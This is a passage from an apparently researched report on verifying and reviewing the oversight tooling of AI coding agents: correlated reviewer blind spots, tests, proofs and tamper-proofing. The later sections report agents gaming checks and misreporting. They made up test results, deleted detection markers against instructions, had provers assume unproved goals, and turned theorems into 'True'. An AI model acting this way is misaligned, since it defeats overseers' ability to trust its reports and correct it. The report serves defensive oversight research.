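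Repairs on this scale also introduce some new faults. At the rate Liu and colleagues found, about 73 of 800 AI-written changes would introduce at least one new issue, though most of the issues would be minor.

Their data also suggest that the last row of the table, which assumes steady repairs, is optimistic. If developers removed a constant share of the remaining issues every month, a smaller share of old issues than of recent ones would survive. But 22.8% of the issues more than nine months old were still there, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. Developers probably fix or delete most issues early and then leave the rest alone. A better model can reverse the build-up only if somebody has it review the old tooling, beginning with components such as the action log, as well as new changes.

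## Testing whether the reviewing model misses what the writing model missed

When a company has a model review its tooling, the reviewer will often be the same model that wrote the code, or a closely related one. The review adds little if the reviewer misses the same problems as the writer, even if the reviewer seems good when judged on its own.

### The sum for two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If they miss faults independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, if the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

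p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for two who miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as high.

Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those, while the correlated one catches only 8. In both cases each reviewer catches 80% of all the faults when tested alone, so testing reviewers one at a time can't reveal the difference.

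### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and each answer is chosen by a vote among the versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it among themselves. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested extra version.

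Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was to handle only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points on a straight line can form.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered several possible reasons, including that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody and that compilers and ordinary testing remove one-off mistakes but leave common misconceptions. If the second is right, the faults that survive until a second review are the ones a second reviewer is least likely to see.

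They cautioned that the result came from a single problem and did not show that N-version programming never works. Coding agents have since made the experiment easy to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Failures again clustered, with a few kinds of bug recurring across versions, but groups of versions were still more reliable on average than single programs.

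### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Having another company's model do the review may help less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

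In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that excludes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also had models judge other models' answers, and every judge scored models more generously when their mistakes were similar to its own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

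Neither study gives a value of ρ for code review. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question. The models are also old, and choosing among listed answers is a different task from noticing an unlisted fault in a long file.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to reviewing. In the study, 37 models checked their own and one another's answers to puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, and the researchers measured how much more often accepted answers were right than randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from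 checking themselves, probably because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of one such family and in 1–2% of those from two older families.

### Models reviewing code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code.

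| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so a model can catch at least some of its own mistakes. Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's failures, but it was also the stronger programmer in this experiment, so the result does not show whether Claude did better because it was a different model or because it was a better one. When GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed no more of the faulty ones than Claude did and broke 13 that worked.

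Part of that damage came from requiring every reviewer to return a complete program. In the cases Xiang and colleagues inspected, when a review did harm, the reviewer had usually thrown away a sound draft and started again. A reviewer that only lists faults can't break anything itself, though it can still waste people's time.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran an experiment with planted errors, which allows a direct count of shared misses. The material was 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors in each. In the main comparison, each pair of reviews found this many of the 150 errors:

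| Two reviews | Found by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, twice in the session that wrote the work | 53 | 97 |
| Claude, in two fresh sessions | 64 | 86 |
| Claude in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 | 85 | 65 |

Claude's fresh session missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually missed 65 of the same errors, a correlation of about 0.31, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict but far from completely.

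Even this result may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than its difference from Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors available for that comparison, and the mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did much better than Claude in a fresh session on the tutorials but slightly worse on the programs, as measured by a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

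In the new analysis, a fresh session by itself made no clear difference to Claude's score, which was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had reported that Claude reviewed its work better when it could not see the conversation that produced it. Asking for a second review in the same session made the results worse.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The program compared the wording of the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also discarded one set of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The other records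 of Claude's reviews are transcriptions made by a Claude session, and there is no raw output to check them against.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

The same problem arises when models check code by writing tests. In the permission-check story, the agent ran tests that passed. If it had also written those tests after changing the check, they might well have confirmed that the check reads the first word of each line, because that is what the changed code did.

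Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had each model write programs from short descriptions, kept only the faulty ones, and asked the same model to write tests. When the model wrote the tests in the conversation that contained its faulty program, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it worked in a new conversation from the description alone, the tests caught about 25%. Instructions to reason step by step or to double-check the tests did not eliminate the difference.

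The usual signs of good testing would not have revealed it. Both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the lines of code, and the larger sets of tests were often worse. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the expected answers. A test can use exactly the input that triggers a fault and still pass, because the wrong output is recorded as the expected answer.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. An agent should therefore write its tests from the description, in a separate session that never sees the code. This takes almost no extra effort, but a 25% catch rate is still poor. The faults in that study were deliberately hard and the models fairly small, yet *How effective are traditional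 test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even after correction and with fault-triggering inputs and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

### The dispute over Claude reviewing Claude

Anthropic has several agents review each pull request, each with a narrow job. Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, argues in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that this works better than one general reviewer, partly because the agents "do not share biases and blindspots".

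Narrow jobs help because an agent that looks only at permissions is more likely to check what happens when one line holds two commands than an agent that must also think about speed and style. But a different instruction changes what a model attends to without changing its weights. In the experiment on the self-modifying agent SICA, three reviewers with different prompts all endorsed skipping the certificate check. Clinton gives no measurement of how often Anthropic's agents miss the same problems, and the quoted claim is too strong without one.

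*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) criticizes a related Anthropic article about the team behind Claude Code, which describes agents that hunt for bugs and others that vote on each finding. Every reviewer is Claude, so all the voters share any blind spot Claude has. Paddo, a developer, has another company's model review each change after Claude. Over five weeks, 51 of these reviews followed a Claude review of the same change, and 29 of them found at least one serious bug. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files.

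This is a selected personal sample, and it is weaker evidence than "29 of 51" suggests. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude had reviewed at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude never had the chance to catch some of these bugs. Claude also decided which findings were real, which could make the count too low if it rejected real bugs that it failed to recognize. Most importantly, nobody had Claude review the same changes a second time. A second Claude review might also have found the missed bugs in some of the 29 cases.

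A few repeated trials by paddo bear more directly on shared blind spots. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four attempts, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80. Every company's model failed on another change. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that a model will miss some problems no matter how many times it repeats the review.

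GitHub's command-line coding agent can already have a Claude model review the work of GPT models, and a GPT model review the work of Claude models, as the critics propose (GitHub, 2026).

In a post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. Giving the judging to a second agent did not fix this by itself, because early versions of the evaluator found real problems and then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making an agent critical of its own work. An engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and after several rounds the grading was reasonable.

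However, instructing the reviewer to be sceptical only helps when it notices a problem and approves the work anyway, not when it fails to notice the problem at all. In the formula, scepticism lowers the miss rates, while using a different model as the reviewer lowers the correlation.

Reducing how often reviewers miss errors and reducing the correlation between their misses can both help a lot. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors with a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same error 12% of the time. Halving both miss rates to 10% lowers that to 5.5%, while keeping them at 20% and cutting the correlation to 0.1 lowers it to 5.6%. A company that can greatly improve its Claude reviewer may therefore gain as much as one that adds an outside model, provided the improvement does not cause too many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate instructions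 can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

### Running the test with known faults

A company can test this itself by giving several reviewers the same faulty changes and recording which faults each one misses.

The best faults to test with are ones the agent really made, because people tend to invent faults that are easy to catch. Konstantinou and colleagues collected real faults by having each model write every program ten times and keeping a version that failed a trusted set of tests. The company could similarly have its agent rewrite the permission check, the action log and the monitor repeatedly and keep versions that fail, as long as people write the tests.

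Past incidents can also be used to test the reviewer, and Anthropic turns each of its own into a test case, according to paddo. Such tests make the existing reviewer look worse than it is, because they include only faults that the checks at the time missed.

Each reviewer should get the task description and the change, and list faults without rewriting anything. People should decide whether each finding describes the planted fault, because a reviewer may flag the right line for the wrong reason. The test set should also include some changes without faults so that the company can count false alarms.

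Anthropic runs a similar test for security. Clinton writes that its staff try to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, whose comments go to people for approval until the reviewers have earned trust. The article doesn't include figures for how often the reviewers catch these changes.

Suppose the invented company tests its usual reviewer, the agent's own model in a fresh session, on 100 faulty changes, and it misses 20. The company is deciding which second reviewer to add. Suppose also that a model's review costs $0.25, a person's costs $50, and each false alarm uses $15 of an engineer's time.

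| Second reviewer | Missed alone | Missed by both | Extra faults caught | False alarms | Cost per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, in the session that wrote the code | 25 | 18 | 2 | 10 | $88 |
| Same model, in another fresh session | 20 | 14 | 6 | 20 | $54 |
| Another company's model | 25 | 9 | 11 | 40 | $57 |
| A person | 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 | $508 |

The second fresh session misses the fewest faults on its own, but when paired with the usual reviewer it adds only slightly more than half as much as the other company's model. The person misses twice as many faults as the usual reviewer but still catches half of those the usual reviewer missed. Spending $508 to catch one more fault would be well worth it in the action log but wasteful in the progress display.

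The $0.25 is realistic for small pieces of code, since reviews in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues cost 12 to 25 cents each. For all three model reviewers in the table, most of the expense is the time people spend on false alarms. In paddo's logs, about one in four of the second models' findings were wrong.

The value of a second review also depends on the task. Anthropic found that its evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout the applications that Claude Opus 4.5 built. With the more capable Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on easier tasks but still helped on those at the edge of the model's ability. A company should therefore measure the benefit separately for each kind of tool.

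A hundred faults are too few to choose between the two best-value options, the second fresh session and the other company's model, because only the 20 that the usual reviewer missed matter for the comparison. Even if the other company's model caught the same 6 of those as the second fresh session and 5 more, two equally good options would show a gap at least that large by chance about 6% of the time. With 400 faults and the same proportions, the difference would be clear.

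Each model should also review each change several times. Song's three fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors, so a single run can give a badly misleading result. If a model catches a fault in two runs out of four, the remedy is to run the same model again, which is inexpensive. The company needs a different reviewer if the model misses the fault every time.

The company should repeat the whole test when it changes either model. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so the models in a new pair could each score better than the old ones while a larger share of their misses overlap. The company should also keep a separate list of the faults that every reviewer missed. If that list includes the permission check that reads only the first word of a command, a fifth reviewer is unlikely to help, but a test that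 runs a harmless command followed by a deletion would expose the fault at once.

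## Using checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

A permission check can be tested by running a harmless command followed by a deletion. The result does not depend on who wrote the check or on a reviewer noticing a flaw. Several other tests work this way. An ordinary program runs them, so a model's blind spots can't change the result, although they can still affect what people ask the program to look for.

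A type checker, for example, confirms before a program runs that each part receives the kind of data it expects. Engineers could make "approved command" a separate kind of data that only the permission check can create, and have the function that runs commands accept nothing else. If an agent later added code that skipped the check, the program would not compile. The table compares type checking with four other methods, each applied to the permission check.

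| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | No code runs a command that skipped the check | The check's own rule is right, and no code gets round the type system |
| Static analysis | The code contains none of the listed faulty patterns | The fault is on the list |
| Tests written before the code | The check gives the expected answer on each line tested | The expected answers are right, and other lines behave similarly |
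| Comparison | The check agrees with another program on many lines | The other program is right, or at least wrong in different places |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every possible line | The statement captures what people want, and the proof checker, compiler and computer work as described |

Type checking and static analysis would miss the rule that reads only the first word, but both take almost no time or compute to run on every change.

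### A C compiler built against a reference

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, working in parallel without a person directing each step. It reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

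Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The test suites were easy to divide among the agents, because each could take a different failing test. But the kernel is one enormous program, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini used GCC, the established compiler, as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one file out of 64 was causing the failure, halving the set each time would find it in six rounds. Different agents could then work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files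 together, and these needed a separate search for pairs.

The compiler still had several faults. It called GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version of that code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler and linker were buggy. With every optimisation on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

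Random testing found more errors in the compiler. Regehr (2026), whose research group built two generators of random C programs, cites early results in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from the other, YARPGen. Csmith doesn't supply the expected output of its programs, so testers compile each one with two compilers, run both executables and compare their output. (Diverse double-compiling instead compares the executables themselves.) YARPGen computes the expected output as it generates each program, so testers don't need a second compiler.

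Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each generator. With 95% confidence, that puts the error rate below about 1 in 67,000 for programs like those each generator writes. If the agents had merely tailored the compiler to its test suites, 11 fixes would hardly have been enough. But the compiler had contained basic errors despite its 99% pass rate, mostly the kind a programmer makes without reading the C standard closely.

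Comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that both programs make. Regehr points out that coding models train on many existing C compilers, so Claude's compiler and GCC may not be fully independent. Comparison covers only the inputs that somebody tries, which are usually valid. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones found that Claude's compiler was very poor at rejecting incorrect C, and that at least one of its optimisations did nothing. Neither fault changes the output of a correct program, so comparing outputs on valid programs would miss both. Some differences in output are harmless, because the C standard leaves the behaviour of certain programs undefined. One of Regehr's shortened programs had undefined behaviour, and Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler's handling of it.

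### When no reference exists

Few companies have a second, trusted permission check to compare with, but they can still generate tests whose correct answers are known in advance, as YARPGen does. A generator could pick three harmless commands, insert a deletion at a random position and join all four into one line. The permission check should block every such line. A check that reads only the first word would wrongly allow three-quarters of them.

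Testers can also look for relations that must hold even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if the check blocks a line, it must also block the same line with a harmless command added to the front. If a program writes a log entry to a file and reads it back, the entry should be unchanged. Testing this would expose the log that cuts off long commands.

Engineers can answer some questions by observing what the computer does. For example, they could run each line in a disposable, isolated environment and compare the commands that actually start with the ones the permission check identified. The lists might differ even when the check is correct, because a line can behave differently on another machine, but a person would have to review only the differences.

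When an agent is supposed to make a tool faster without changing what it does, the old version is a natural standard to check the new one against. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents had to supply a faster program and a proof that it was equivalent to the existing one. Such a proof rules out new faults, but the faster program keeps any faults the old one had.

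### Letting an untrusted author supply the proof

A proof can cover every possible case, not only the ones somebody tests. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof consists of small steps, and each must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. This checking takes no ingenuity, although finding the proof can take a great deal.

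The model that writes a proof therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving Claude Code whole lemmas and letting it choose how to prove them. A confused or even deceptive model could do no harm there, as long as the kernel was sound and the agent could not change the lemmas.

These checks depend on the kernel being correct, and kernels have bugs. In July 2026 somebody published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof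 only a few lines long. One defence is to run the same proof through several kernels. The presentation *Lean* lists independent ones written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between them would show that at least one is faulty.

### A permission rule made precise

A proof needs an exact statement, and writing one is harder than it looks. Take the rule "no command runs without a recorded permission". A first attempt might be:

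For every run of a command, the log contains an earlier approval of that command.

This allows a thousand runs on one approval. It also depends on what "that command" means. If two commands count as the same when their first words match, an approval to list files also covers a line that lists them and then deletes them. So let c be the complete text of a command, and let R(c, t) and A(c, t) be the number of times that people have seen c run and approved it, respectively, up to time t. More exactly, R counts every run, observed or not, and A counts approvals in the log. The rule becomes

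R(c, t) ≤ A(c, t) for every command c and every time t.

Now each approval covers at most one run of exactly the text that somebody approved.

Suppose an engineer approves the command `./clean.sh`, which runs a script that deletes temporary files. The agent then edits the script to delete the customer database and runs the command. R and A are both 1, so the rule holds even though the database has been deleted. The approval could include a fingerprint of the script's contents, but the script might read its list of folders from another file, which the agent could also edit. Each fix makes the statement longer, and no proof can establish that it covers everything people meant.

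*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves a property of this kind for a permission monitor whose core is written in Lean. An approval names the exact operation and arguments, and the arguments refer to immutable stored values. The core marks the approval as used before the tool runs, so even a failed attempt uses it up. The guarantee assumes that every call goes through the monitor and that the Python code around the core relays calls faithfully. It doesn't cover whether the person who approved the call judged correctly, and the monitor can enforce only rules that someone has written down.

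The same study shows how widening a permission can block work that the old rules allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor tries the permissions in that order. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A a second time but can no longer delete B. On 51 rule changes written for the study, the checker certified all 21 that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that didn't. But it also certified a change that let an agent send a report twice instead of once, because it checks whether old work remains possible, not whether the change allows new harm.

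Precise specification can help with even a small approval gate. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, specified one this way and checked it with several tools, which exposed two defects that earlier testing had missed.

### Faults outside the proved part

Verified compilers are the main precedent. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that any program it successfully compiles behaves only as the source allows, provided the source avoids undefined behaviour. The first version took about three person-years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its proof starts after the compiler has read the source text and stops before the assembler and linker. Researchers testing CompCert with Csmith found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisations. CakeML, a compiler for a version of ML, has a proof that extends to machine code and covers the software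 that manages memory while a program runs.

AI-written software shows a similar pattern. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked the library with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on, and a crash in the library's unverified code for reading archive files.

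*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes tests of Axon, a verified compiler. Claude Code wrote all of Axon's code and proofs under Rinard's supervision. The proofs concern a mathematical model of the processor, and an unverified program turns the compiler's output into text. Rinard ran random instruction sequences both in the model and on a real processor, and 82% of the first 8,200 exposed a defect. In one case, the model ordered negative fractional numbers backwards, so the proofs assumed behaviour that the real processor doesn't have. Five repairs fixed all of these failures, and the next 4,600 sequences exposed none.

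*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) reports the most ambitious of these cases, a small JavaScript engine with a proof that it never crashes on any input. Guided by one researcher, agents wrote about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. Of the researcher's roughly 180 prompts, 68 just praised the work and asked the agents to continue. The proof doesn't establish that the engine computes the right answers.

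Two bugs survived the first proof because the model of the computer, written by the same agent as the proofs, made the same optimistic assumptions as the engine's code. For instance, the engine generates new machine code as it runs and must then ask the system to clear out old instructions. This request can fail, and the engine ignored the failure. The model of the computer left out stored instructions, so the proof still passed. An agent based on a different AI model, asked which assumptions were unrealistic, spotted both problems within minutes. After the researcher's team of agents corrected the model of the computer, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

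### Who writes the specification

When a model writes the code, the statement to prove and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect all three, and the proof can still pass. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote security software for which a prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. In the code for secure remote logins, the agent had swapped two of the values used to derive each encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of those values. Running the software against OpenSSH, an independently written program, exposed the error when the first encrypted message failed.

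A model can also pass a check by weakening what has to be proved. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. When Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert into Lean, the code built successfully, but the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had become `True`, which is trivial to prove.

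A model can write a specification that is true but too weak to catch faults. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model that asserted that the length of a list is at least zero, which is true of every list, whether or not the program is faulty. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models that see faulty code alongside the requirements may write specifications that are weak or that repeat the code's mistake, and more elaborate prompting did not fully solve this problem. As with tests, a model that drafts a specification should work from the request and never see the code.

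For the tools that matter most, people should write the statement themselves, or at least review every line of it. This is feasible because the statement is usually far shorter than the code or the proof. Ebner's researcher could skip most of the 485,000 lines, and needed only to read the theorem, the model of the computer and the list of assumptions, and to check that the proof had no gaps.

Reviewers should also test whether programs known to be wrong satisfy the specification. If the check that reads only the first word satisfies it, the specification is too weak. The lean-zip theorem, taken alone, would be true of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Reviewers can find such gaps quickly by imagining the simplest program that would satisfy the specification.

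### How much of the tooling these checks can cover

Mechanical checks suit software that records and enforces much better than software that judges. For the invented company, the division might look like this.

| Component | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Every command in the operating system's record is in the log, complete and in order | Which kinds of action to record |
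| Reward code | Changing only the written reasoning never changes the score | Whether a high score reflects good work |
| Monitor | Every log entry reaches the monitor, and every alarm reaches a person | Whether an action is harmful |
| Evaluator | Every task counts once, and the totals are right | Whether the tasks resemble real work |
| Isolation | No network rule allows a connection to the outside | Whether the rules describe the real network |
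| Permission check | No command runs without its own approval | Whether the approval was wise |

Some of these checks need no proof. For example, a type checker can ensure that the function that scores an answer never receives the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the score. This check would have prevented the accidents at Google and Anthropic.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Audit records and the rule that every tool call must pass a checkpoint are well suited to formal treatment. A program can also check that a recorded permission exists, but it can't check whether the record faithfully represents what a person wanted unless somebody first translates that wish into formal terms. *FAVA* (2026), which checks agents' permissions with a logic solver, likewise guarantees its result only for the formal rules, not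 for the step that extracts those rules from ordinary language.

The labour needed for formal proof is less of an obstacle than it was. Philipp estimates that one encryption component took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work, though this is a single comparison. SafeJIT needed about 75 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, a 200-line permission check would need 15,000 lines of proof, which an agent could write and nobody would have to read. Proving properties of an entire harness that an agent rewrites every week would be much harder, and much of what people want from a harness has no precise statement.

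Mechanical checks could therefore provide most of the assurance that the action log, the isolation and the permission check work, and could protect the connections between the other components. They can't show whether the monitor recognises harmful intent. The same command to delete a folder of old logs may be routine housekeeping or an attempt to hide something. The company would have to plant examples of each to estimate how often the monitor judges them correctly.

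## Keeping tests, logs and permissions out of the agent's reach

A mechanical check is useful only while the agent cannot change it. If the invented company's agent can edit the test that runs a harmless command followed by a deletion, it can make the test pass by weakening it instead of repairing the permission check, and that may be less work. The same problem arises if the agent can edit the log that the monitor reads or the permissions that limit what the agent can run.

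### How selection can favour a change to the scoring

A self-modifying agent does not have to intend any of this, because the program around it usually selects versions only by their scores. A version may score higher because it does better work, or because it changes how the score is calculated, what the log records or which tasks count. Suppose each genuine improvement adds two or three points, while one careless edit adds 15 by making the scoring code count crashed tasks as passes. The program will select the version with the careless edit over any version with a genuine improvement, and later versions will inherit the edit.

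Such edits can be accepted even if they are rare. If 1% of proposed changes raise the score this way, the chance that at least one of 80 proposals does so is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Roesner and Kohno modified for their contamination experiments. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it, the model's weights never change. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats these steps:

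1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers and agents with few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add to itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on a few coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
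5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, later raised a small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only its harness.

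At least some of the original gain was real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, without having evolved on that benchmark. But Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, got a less encouraging result when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model. The agent's score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on the tasks used for selection, but fell by about one point on each of two other benchmarks. An agent can adapt too closely to a set of tasks without touching the scoring, so this result doesn't suggest tampering.

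### False test records and missing markers

Zhang and colleagues found that when a session grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run tests, followed by the results, without running anything. In one case, the made-up results showed six tests passing in a thousandth of a second. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, reports in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that this text stayed in the agent's working history, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

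The false record would have misled anyone who relied on the agent's log to find out what had been tested. It could not directly raise the agent's score, because it did not change the benchmark's own tests.

The researchers then asked the system to correct this behavior in itself. The harness already added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A separate function checked the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool's output. Agents scored up to 2 points for using real tools and avoiding such imitation.

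Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, even though its instructions told it to leave them alone. The checking function then had nothing to detect, and the model could still invent results.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents during self-modification because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see it. Hiding the function did not prevent the gaming, because the function relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. The researchers discovered the gaming because the archive, which the agents could not edit, contained every change.

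This experiment shows that a company should protect a checker's inputs, such as the log that a monitor reads, as well as the checker itself. It used three tasks and a model from 2024, so it does not measure how common such edits are.

### An audit of five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to measure how often self-modification damages the checks. They define harness tampering as changes that raise measured performance without improving real capability, or that break requirements such as staying within permissions and keeping complete records. Their opening example is a long, mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves the result.

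Wang and colleagues classify each case of tampering by where it happens (running a version, scoring it, selecting it, recording it, or passing material to later versions) and by which of seven requirements it breaks. The labels do not depend on what the model intended or whether the change helped it, so a mistake that corrupts a record counts as tampering.

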